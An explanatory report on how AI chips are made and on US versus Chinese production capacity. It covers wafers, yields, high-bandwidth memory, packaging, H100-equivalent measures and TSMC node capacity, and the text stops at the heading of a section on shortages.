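# US and Chinese capacity to make advanced AI chips: wafers, shortages and restrictions on chipmaking tools

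## How an AI chip is made, and who makes it

An AI chip is a processor that does the enormous number of multiplications and additions behind AI models, most of them at the same time. Data centres run thousands of these chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the most powerful ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. China has its own chip designers and factories. US export rules keep the best foreign chips and chipmaking machines out of the country, so China's supply of computing power depends increasingly on what those factories can produce.

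Governments count chips because the amount of computing power ("compute") limits what anyone can do with AI. Training a large model takes a huge amount of arithmetic, and a developer with more chips can do more of it in the same time. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4 (2023) on a reported 25,000 of a newer, faster type. Answering users and running AI agents also take chip time, so the stock of chips caps how many users and agents a company or country can serve. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil because both are scarce, concentrated and vulnerable to embargo. The comparison favors IAPS's view that export controls work, though imperfectly. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. For example, the Chinese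 developer DeepSeek matched GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS argues that developers use such savings to build larger models and serve more users, and developers have in fact kept buying chips.

### Design

Most of the companies in this report either design chips or make them. A designer without its own chip factory, or fab, is called "fabless", and a company that makes other companies' designs is called a foundry. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of lithography machines, lists Nvidia and AMD as fabless companies and TSMC as a foundry in its introduction *How microchips are made*. Intel and Samsung both design and make chips.

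Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are the leading American designers of AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the parts these four use. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processors (GPUs), which were originally built for drawing images but turned out to suit AI. Google designed its TPU for AI from the start. In China, the telecoms company Huawei leads with its Ascend line. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, puts Cambricon next, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several startups that ship modest numbers of chips.

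Engineers start with requirements for speed, power and cost. They turn these into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use specialised software to translate it into a physical layout. Along the way, they simulate the circuit, scan the code for errors and write formal proofs about parts of the logic. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS.

A chip's layout works with only one manufacturing process. The foundry supplies a "process design kit", the information needed to draw and check a chip for that process. Moving to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design, so a Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC also loses some of its engineering work.

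A chipmaking process is named after its node, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once referred to the size of the transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's logic. It is now arbitrary, according to *Semiconductors 101*, a primer from Singapore's Economic Development Board, and a smaller number means a newer process with more transistors in the same area. Transistor density is the more useful figure. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC 3 nm process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip, and 113 million for N+3, the best process that China's leading foundry, SMIC, runs in mass production. People use node labels loosely, and Epoch AI itself calls N+3 a 7 nm process in one place and "5–7 nm equivalent" in another.

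### On the wafer

Once the layout of a chip like Nvidia's Blackwell (the generation before Rubin) is final, a mask maker turns it into a set of photomasks, stencil-like plates that each carry the pattern for one exposure. The fab also needs wafers, which are discs of extremely pure silicon, 300 mm across, that a supplier has sliced from a grown crystal and polished. The fab then begins a cycle of steps that it repeats for layer after layer.

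1. A deposition machine lays a thin film over the wafer. Depending on the layer, the film conducts electricity, insulates, or does something in between (a semiconductor).
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
3. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through or off the mask and shrinks the pattern onto the resist.
4. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist has left it bare. What remains is the pattern, in solid material.
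5. For some layers, a further machine fires ions into the silicon to change how well parts of it conduct, which is what makes a transistor possible. Polishing and cleaning prepare the surface for the next film.

The early rounds build the transistors, and the later ones build the metal wiring between them. ASML says that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres. The whole wafer is processed together, so all its dies (the rectangles of circuit that are later separated) are made at the same time. A speck of dust can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield.

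Lithography gets the most attention of these steps because it determines how small the transistors can be, as Li (2023) explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* on ASML's website. ASML sells lithography machines, but few people in the industry would dispute the point. Leading fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and the coarser ones with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print its fine layers with DUV by exposing them several times.

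Making a chip takes three to four months, according to ASML, which counts hundreds of steps on one page and thousands on another, depending on what is called a step. Any count of finished chips therefore reflects decisions that a fab made several months earlier. For instance, when Epoch AI estimates how many finished Huawei chips Chinese memory wafers will supply, it allows five months between the wafers and the chips.

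TSMC does this work for all four of the American designers. IAPS estimates that it does 90% of the world's leading-edge logic manufacturing, "logic" meaning the dies that compute, as opposed to memory. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of revenue among foundries of every kind at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 6% and SMIC's at 5%. SMIC's share includes revenue from old processes as well as new ones, so it reflects the company's large overall size and is a poor guide to how many AI dies it can make.

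Few companies supply these machines, and five matter here. ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, and it also sells DUV ones. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strong in deposition and etching. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and measurement equipment, which finds defects before a fab does more work on a bad wafer. Tokyo Electron, from Japan, sells deposition and etching machines and the equipment that coats wafers with resist. Dutch and Japanese companies dominate lithography, while American and Japanese ones dominate deposition, etching and process control, according to *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET was arguing for joint export controls on lithography machines, which it identified as China's main choke point.

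SMIC's advanced production depends on the same foreign equipment. According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, the foundry has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by running the foreign machines it already owns at their limits.

### Memory and packaging

A finished wafer usually goes to a different plant, where a diamond saw cuts it into dies and testers separate the working dies from the defective ones. For an ordinary chip, the remaining steps are fairly simple: the die is put in a protective case and given electrical contacts. An AI chip requires additional steps because of its memory.

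The logic die can process data far faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make HBM, a memory maker stacks dies of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and servers, and connects them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the logic die, and thousands of connections carry data between the two. A circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, so both parts rest on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with fine copper wiring.

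Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A lithography machine cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers also use packaging to get past that limit. Blackwell has two logic dies of about the maximum size, with eight stacks of HBM around them. People use "chip" for both the logic die and the whole package, which often causes confusion when chips are counted. Here, "AI chip" means the whole package.

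Packaging is easier than making the wafer, but each failure wastes more. A package contains several expensive parts that have already passed their tests, and one bad join can ruin them all.

HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the four American designers' spending on chip components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the figures are rounded).

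China's nearest equivalent is CXMT, which had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the same quarter. But no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume in late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT was then about to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type that accounts for most HBM sales today, according to anonymous sources cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in testing. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since 2024, with no confirmed output. Huawei designs its own HBM and does not disclose who makes it.

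The German think tank MERICS describes China as a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips, but behind in making advanced ones. Tongfu, a Chinese packaging company, has worked with CXMT on HBM samples.

### In the data centre

After packaging, each chip is tested a final time, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Those that pass go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into racks. Nvidia's current design links 72 GPUs in one rack, and any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. Huawei needs more chips because each one is less powerful, but Epoch AI considers these large systems the area where the company competes best. CEIAS reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, partly because its software is much more mature.

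### Who depends on whom

The US chip industry is strongest in design, and most of its manufacturing is done abroad. According to President Trump's January 2026 proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the US consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Those figures cover all chips, including those in cars and pacemakers, and were used to justify a tariff, so they are a poor guide to AI chips in particular. AI chips still follow the same general pattern. A Blackwell is an American design, but its logic dies come from a Taiwanese company that depends on Dutch machines, and most of the world's HBM is Korean.

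Chinese designers have far less choice because US export rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them. That leaves factories in China, which for the most advanced logic largely means SMIC. But Chinese designers have found ways around the rules, and a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, to rely much more heavily on SMIC. It suspects that this is why Huawei shrank the logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

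Neither country could equip a leading-edge fab from its own toolmakers. The January proclamation lists advanced lithography and etching tools among the equipment that the United States does not produce enough of. But American designers can have their chips made at a foundry that has the Dutch lithography machines, while Chinese designers mostly cannot.

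## Counting output: wafers, dies, chips and computing power

How far China appears to be behind the US depends on whether output is counted in chips or in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei would then produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, because the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast on paper.

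The units follow the order of production. Installed capacity is the number of wafers that a fab's machines could process in a month, and wafer starts are the number it actually begins. After those come finished wafers, good dies (the ones that work), packaged chips and shipped chips. Analysts then convert the chips into a common measure of speed, usually H100-equivalents, or add up their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data from memory. Getting from wafers to computing power takes a chain of multiplications and one division:

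computing power = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield × performance per chip

Analysts use the chain in both directions. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD sold from their published revenue, then divides to get the number of wafers those chips used. For Chinese designers, analysts mostly start from wafers or memory and multiply forward, guessing several of the factors. Errors in these factors also multiply, so an analyst who sets three of them 20% too high gets an answer 73% too high.

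### Capacity and wafers

Installed capacity depends on a fab's machines, but a fab does not always have enough orders to keep them busy. SMIC used 68.1% of its capacity in early 2023 and 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The same capacity would produce over a third more wafers at the 2026 rate than at the 2023 rate.

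SMIC reported shipping 2.9 million wafers in that quarter, measured in "8-inch equivalents". A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 1.3 million 300 mm wafers, or 430,000 a month. Nearly all of them come from older processes. China's whole output at 7 nm or better was under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, according to Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

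Even a count of advanced wafers is a poor guide to AI chip output, since the same production lines also make phone and computer processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers for AI chips in 2025, and that Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. Comparing TSMC's and SMIC's advanced wafer output therefore mostly compares their production of other chips, but it gives some idea of how much each company could increase AI chip production by making fewer of them.

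Capacity forecasts usually give the monthly rate at the end of a year, and multiplying that by 12 overstates the year's output if capacity is growing. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at roughly 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (the midpoints of their ranges). Twelve months at the final rate would be 840,000 wafers. Assuming steady growth between the two dates, as Epoch AI does, gives a total of about 645,000 for 2025.

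### Dies per wafer

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some of the silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies, which Du, Huang and Zardini (2026) use in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, is

N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of one die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim: it is the circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

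For a 300 mm wafer and a 665 mm² die, the size of each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910C, the formula gives 106 − 26 = 80 dies. For a 400 mm² die, about the size in the newer Ascend 950, it gives about 143. Fabs also lose a few millimetres at the wafer's edge. Epoch AI allows 3 mm, which lowers the 910C count from 80 to about 77. Zafar, working from a snippet of a Morgan Stanley report on social media, says in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank uses 78 for the 910C die.

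This arithmetic can catch mistakes. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) work at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells its analysis and argues for tighter export controls. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, they wrote that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies per month. At 80 dies each, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, even if every die works, so they probably meant millions per year.

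### Yield

The simplest yield model is

Y = e^(−AD)

where D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area, now in square centimetres. AD is then the average number of defects per die. If defects land at random, e^(−AD) is the chance that a die has none. Because area is in the exponent, doubling it squares the yield: a fab that gets 70% on one die gets 49% on a die twice the size.

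Epoch AI illustrates the problem with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has a 137 mm² die. If 70% of these dies work, which is an assumption and not a measurement, there are about 0.26 defects per cm², and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. At the same defect rate, 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, or 14 of the 80 on a wafer. For 400 mm² dies, the yield would be 35%, or 50 of 143. A wafer of 400 mm² dies would therefore produce more than twice as much working silicon as a wafer of 665 mm² dies.

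The simple formula tends to be too pessimistic about large dies. Defects cluster, as *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* explains, and ten defects bunched together ruin fewer dies than ten spread around. One of the most widely used alternatives, according to Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, is the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A low α means defects are heavily clustered, and as α grows the result approaches that of the simple formula. Du and colleagues use values from 2 to 5 for 28 nm chips. If α is 2 and the phone die again has a 70% yield, a wafer holds 21 good dies of 665 mm² instead of 14, or 50% more. Outsiders can only guess α for SMIC's 7 nm process.

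Whether a die counts as "good" is also partly a commercial decision. An AI die contains many copies of the same core, so a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die at a lower specification. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore distinguishes baseline yield from "effective yield under redundancy", which includes dies that still work despite a fault. Press reports of SMIC's yield rarely specify which measure they use, and the two could differ a lot for a large die.

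### A year's chips from 10,000 wafers a month

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, all for AI chips, starts 120,000 a year. With 14 good dies of 665 mm² per wafer, it makes 1.68 million good dies a year. Each chip needs two dies, so that is enough for 840,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's chips survive packaging, which would leave about 670,000. With 50 good dies of 400 mm² per wafer, the same calculation gives 6 million dies, enough for 3 million chips before packaging losses and 2.4 million after.

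Packaging yield is uncertain too, but within a narrower range. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI puts the yield of TSMC's mature CoWoS packaging process at 95–99%. Raising the yield from 75% to 97% would increase output by less than a third.

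Die yield matters much more. The table uses the simple formula and varies only the defect rate, keeping the 10,000 wafers a month, two dies per chip and 80% packaging yield. Morgan Stanley puts the yield for the 910B, which has one 665 mm² die, at 30% in 2025 and 70% by 2027.

In between is the 0.13 defects per cm² that Feng and Ma assumed for TSMC's 7 nm process when it was new.

| Defects per cm² | Where the rate comes from | Two 665 mm² dies: die yield and chips a year | Two 400 mm² dies: die yield and chips a year |
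|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Epoch AI's phone-die illustration | 18%, 0.67 million | 35%, 2.4 million |
| 0.18 | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 30%, 1.2 million | 48%, 3.3 million |
| 0.13 | Feng and Ma, early TSMC 7 nm | 42%, 1.6 million | 59%, 4.1 million |
| 0.05 | Morgan Stanley, by 2027 | 70%, 2.7 million | 81%, 5.5 million |

Annual output of the large-die chip rises from 0.67 million to 2.7 million with no extra wafers. The bottom row looks optimistic, since SMIC would need less than half the defect rate that Feng and Ma assumed for TSMC's new process. Morgan Stanley may be counting partly defective dies as good, which would make the 70% figure more plausible.

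All of these figures are upper limits, because a good die is useless without memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends, including those with dies from TSMC, because Huawei did not have enough HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that a count of chips does not show which component is limiting production.

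Mixing up dies and packages can throw an estimate off by a factor of two. JP Morgan forecast that Chinese fabs would make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei in 2026. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* treats this as close to the number of finished processors, but if all the dies went into 910Cs, which use two dies each, they would make at most 425,000 processors. Nvidia caused similar confusion by announcing its Rubin rack as the "NVL144", which counts dies, and later renaming it the "NVL72", which counts packages, without changing the number of either.

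### How long production takes

JP Morgan estimates that a wafer started at SMIC takes about eight months to become a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the "three months" is TSMC's time for the wafer alone. In 3DTested's more detailed account, JP Morgan's eight months consist of six for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm wafer, then another 30 to 60 for packaging. SMIC therefore takes six months to make a wafer, compared with three at TSMC, and eight months to make a finished chip, compared with four or five.

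SMIC's repeated exposures for each fine layer probably explain part of the delay, but they can't explain all of it, because TSMC's original 7 nm process also used only DUV lithography and was much faster. SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines, or its fabs may be slower and less automated.

A slow fab can still have a high monthly output once production is steady, but it has more wafers in progress. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month would have 60,000 in progress at SMIC's pace and a little over 30,000 at TSMC's. The delay matters more when a fab is expanding. Suppose a fab has been starting 10,000 wafers a month and raises that steadily to 20,000 over a calendar year. Its year-end rate equals 240,000 wafers a year, but it starts only 180,000 during the year. The chips it finishes that year come from about 127,000 wafers if production takes eight months, or about 143,000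 if it takes four and a half.

### Made, shipped and in use

Designers sometimes make chips that they can't sell, or don't sell until much later. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses. Earlier that year, new US restrictions had left Nvidia with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a weaker chip that it designed for China. Sales figures would miss both groups at first, even though making them had used wafers, memory and packaging. For 2025, Epoch AI compares the 800,000 Ascends that Huawei *produced* with the 4.5 million chips that Nvidia *sold*, which somewhat understates Nvidia's lead in production.

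Customers seem to keep AI chips in inventory only briefly. JPMorgan estimated in November 2026 that cloud providers held just two to three weeks' worth, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (2026).

Annual production is a flow, and the chips already in data centres are a stock. Patel and colleagues were describing the stock when they wrote in September 2025 that the United States had more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power. A country's share of the stock can be very different from its share of production. Nvidia still had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to Bernstein analysts cited by Tom's Hardware, so much of the computing power in Chinese data centres came from chips that Chinese factories did not make. Those chips keep working after imports stop, but they don't help China make replacements or additional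 chips.

### H100-equivalents

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in FP8, an 8-bit number format, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplying by the number of chips. The Ascend 950 has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100.

The 910C does not support FP8 natively, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second. Huawei's 384-chip system reaches roughly 300,000 trillion operations per second, or about 780 trillion per chip, so a 910C counts as about 0.79 H100s.

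With these values and the original defect rate, 670,000 chips like the 910C equal about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and 2.4 million like the Ascend 950 equal about 1.2 million. Using the smaller die therefore gives 3.6 times as many chips but only 2.3 times as much computing power.

Counting in H100-equivalents stops a weak chip from counting as much as a strong one, and anyone can check the figures against published specifications. But the choice of number format makes a large difference to the result. The 910C beats the newer 950 on this measure, yet a developer whose model runs in FP8 would probably find the 950 faster, because the 910C has to use another format. Format may also explain why Tom's Hardware places the 950PR, one of the 950's two versions, between the H100 and its successor, the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The 950PR reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second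 in FP4, a cruder 4-bit format, which matches the H100's speed in FP8.

The most important factor that H100-equivalents omit is memory. The 950PR and its sibling, the 950DT, have the same logic dies and therefore the same H100-equivalent value, but the 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes per second from memory and the 950DT can read 4. Arithmetic usually limits how fast a chatbot processes a user's prompt, while memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it writes the answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again. The 950DT would therefore be much better at writing answers.

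Epoch AI therefore also measures output in memory bandwidth, where Huawei trails by less. Counting only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic and 71 times in bandwidth. For 2028, it forecasts about 100 times and 32 times. Bandwidth alone is also misleading, because a chip with fast memory and slow logic scores well but would struggle with long prompts and much of training.

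Large models run on many chips at once, so performance also depends on the network connecting them. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its rack but only 100 to chips outside it. A thousand H100-equivalents with poor connections can therefore do less than a thousand with good ones. Huawei advertises fast links for its coming 8,192-chip system, but the advertised speed is the rate at which one chip can send data into the network. Distant chips have to share links, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to work out how much this slows communication between them.

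Software can matter even more. SemiAnalysis tested one type of Nvidia rack with two programs for running AI models, at the same response speed for each user. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second with one program and 9,228 with the other, although the H100-equivalent count was the same. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks the real gap between their chips is probably wider than the gap in H100-equivalents.

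## American designers, TSMC and chips made on American soil

By the end of 2026, TSMC should be able to process roughly 470,000 wafers a month at 5 nm or better. American companies buy most of them, but only about 30,000 a month come from TSMC's factory in Arizona. The comparison with China depends heavily on which of these numbers is counted as US capacity. China reportedly makes 20,000 wafers a month or fewer at 7 nm or better. TSMC as a whole can process more than twenty times as many, while its Arizona factory makes perhaps one and a half times as many, on a better process.

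While trade continues, the total number of chips made for American designers matters more than the number made on American soil, because Nvidia can supply American data centres with chips from Taiwan as easily as with chips from Arizona. Domestic production matters if a war or blockade cuts Taiwan off.

### How designers book wafers, packaging and memory

A designer tells TSMC how many wafers it expects to need on a given node, often years ahead, and TSMC decides how many to allocate. In return, the designer usually commits to buying them. It may also pay part of the price in advance, which helps TSMC pay for machines and leaves the designer with the loss if its chips sell poorly. These commitments can be hard for outsiders to see. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia and AMD record their advance commitments to TSMC and the memory makers as purchase obligations rather than inventory.

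TSMC also takes a large risk when it builds fabs. A possible fab in Texas would cost $22.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), and would take years to build. TSMC therefore examines the plans of its customers' customers as well as its customers' orders. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that it had sent teams to the US to check the cloud companies' progress on their data centres and whether they had the electricity to run them, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*.

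For years Apple was the customer whose orders justified each new TSMC node. SemiAnalysis estimates that Apple took nearly all of TSMC's leading-edge output when 3 nm was new and projects that Apple will take less than half at 2 nm, because AI chip designers now want the newest processes too.

To get AI chips, a designer needs both wafers and a place on a CoWoS packaging line about eight weeks before the chip ships. Its HBM, which it buys from a memory maker under a separate contract, has to be there by then. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for data-centre GPUs is mainly HBM. Google relies on Broadcom for some of this work on its TPU, and Amazon relies on companies such as Marvell and Alchip for its Trainium. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that memory had been so scarce that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new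 production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

Manufacturing capacity comes under strain when several big customers move to the same node at once, as happened at 3 nm in 2026. Nvidia is moving from 4 nm to 3 nm with Rubin. Google's newer TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 also use 3 nm, as do many of the processors and network chips installed alongside them. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were already using it for phone chips. Because a chip's layout works on only one process, none of these companies can quickly switch to a node with spare capacity.

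In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) call TSMC a "kingmaker". They report that it gives AI customers priority over phone makers because AI chips are larger and more expensive and have driven most of its growth. TSMC can also charge more. In June 2026 it was planning to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year, according to supply chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, published in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, that Nvidia and Apple still had the largest allocations in September and that Amazon had recently won more 3 nm capacity.

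### What TSMC can make each month

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity by node, so the figures come from analysts and from anonymous people at its suppliers. The suppliers stand to gain from rumours of expansion because they sell the machines and materials for it.

Epoch AI estimates TSMC's 5 nm output, which includes the 4 nm versions that Nvidia uses for Blackwell, by dividing revenue from the node by an estimated price of $17,500 a wafer. This gives 576,000 wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 192,000 a month. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was about $40 billion. Around 85% of that probably came from wafers, as in late 2025, and 5 nm brought in 33% of wafer revenue, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026). The same method then gives about 215,000 wafers a month, or 200,000 if the price has risen by 7%.

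The 3 nm share was 30%. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 a wafer, that comes to 171,000 wafers a month, within the range of 160,000 to 175,000 that TechNode's sources gave for the same quarter. The two methods share no inputs, so this is the best-supported number of the set. Capacity should pass 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, up from 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025, according to *台積電先進製程大擴產 明年計畫曝光 營收將續寫新高*, a September report from the Taiwanese news group UDN (聯合新聞網). TSMC declined to comment on the report.

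The 2 nm figures are less certain. 聯合新聞網 (UDN) gives 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and 110,000 for mid-2027. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) has a higher figure in its title, and Comptoir Hardware, citing UDN two weeks later, gives 120,000 for the end of 2026. All of these are targets, and output was only about 20,000 a month at the end of July. In the third quarter, 2 nm brought in 8% of sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. If 2 nm wafers cost the same as 3 nm ones, that would be about 53,000 a month, but they cost more, so the actual number is lower. Wafers are finished several months after they are started, so revenue can't yet confirm the year-end targets or rule them out.

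| Process | Wafers a month | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and 4 nm | 192,000 | Q4 2025 | Epoch AI, from revenue |
| 5 nm and 4 nm | 200,000–215,000 | Q2 2026 | Same method, newer revenue |
| 3 nm | 160,000–175,000 | Q2 2026 | TechNode's supply chain sources |
| 3 nm | over 180,000 | End of 2026 | Target, 聯合新聞網 |
| 2 nm | 90,000–120,000 | End of 2026 | Targets, three press reports |
| CoWoS packaging | 65,000–75,000 | End of 2025 | Analysts' range, from Epoch AI |
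| CoWoS packaging | 90,000–110,000 | End of 2026 | Projection, from Epoch AI |

The CoWoS rows count interposer wafers, so adding them to the logic wafers would be a mistake.

### How much of it goes into AI chips

In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced (3 nm to 5 nm) logic dies, according to Epoch AI.

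To get these shares, Epoch AI first estimated how much of each input existed. It worked out logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, as above, and scaled up slightly for other foundries. It used analysts' year-end capacity figures for CoWoS and Micron's estimate of the total market, $35 billion in 2025, for HBM. It then took each designer's chip sales, added the chips and parts Nvidia and AMD held in inventory, and used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to work out what those chips had consumed. It shifted each input back to allow for production delays. It ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers and reported the middle result.

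In a revised version from May 2026, the four designers use an estimated 80–85% of CoWoS and about 11% of advanced logic. Among other changes, the revision assumes a shorter delay between making the logic wafer and selling the chip. HBM is still in the tightest supply of the three. According to Epoch AI, the four designers' HBM use exceeded the modeled supply in about 5% of the simulations for 2025, so either supply was almost exhausted or some of the inputs are slightly off.

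The logic share is small because phones, PCs and network equipment use the same nodes, while few products other than AI chips need HBM or CoWoS. Twelve percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers is about 400,000 a year. The four leading American designers therefore needed about 34,000 advanced wafers a month for all their AI chips in 2025, only slightly more than TSMC's Arizona factory now makes for all its customers.

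That comparison is quickly going out of date. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving very little for phones and PCs. These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 12% because they cover only 3 nm, where AI designers are concentrating their new chips. They also include the processors and network chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out.

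If 3 nm capacity rises steadily from about 125,000 to 180,000 wafers a month during 2026, the year's output is about 1.8 million wafers, and AI's share is about 1.1 million. The AI share is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for 3 nm to 5 nm together in 2025, and it excludes the 4 nm wafers for Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026. Some of the increase comes from the wider definition.

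In one of SemiAnalysis's examples, Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubins, or about six per wafer. But if Rubin's two dies are near the maximum size, as Blackwell's are, a wafer holds about 65 dies, enough for 32 Rubins before any losses. Defects and the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin system would explain part of the difference, but probably not a factor of five. If their whole model uses the same assumption, they have overstated how many wafers AI needs. AI is still clearly adding to demand for 3 nm wafers, since every major American AI designer is moving to that node, which was already busy.

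### From a packaging shortage to a wafer shortage

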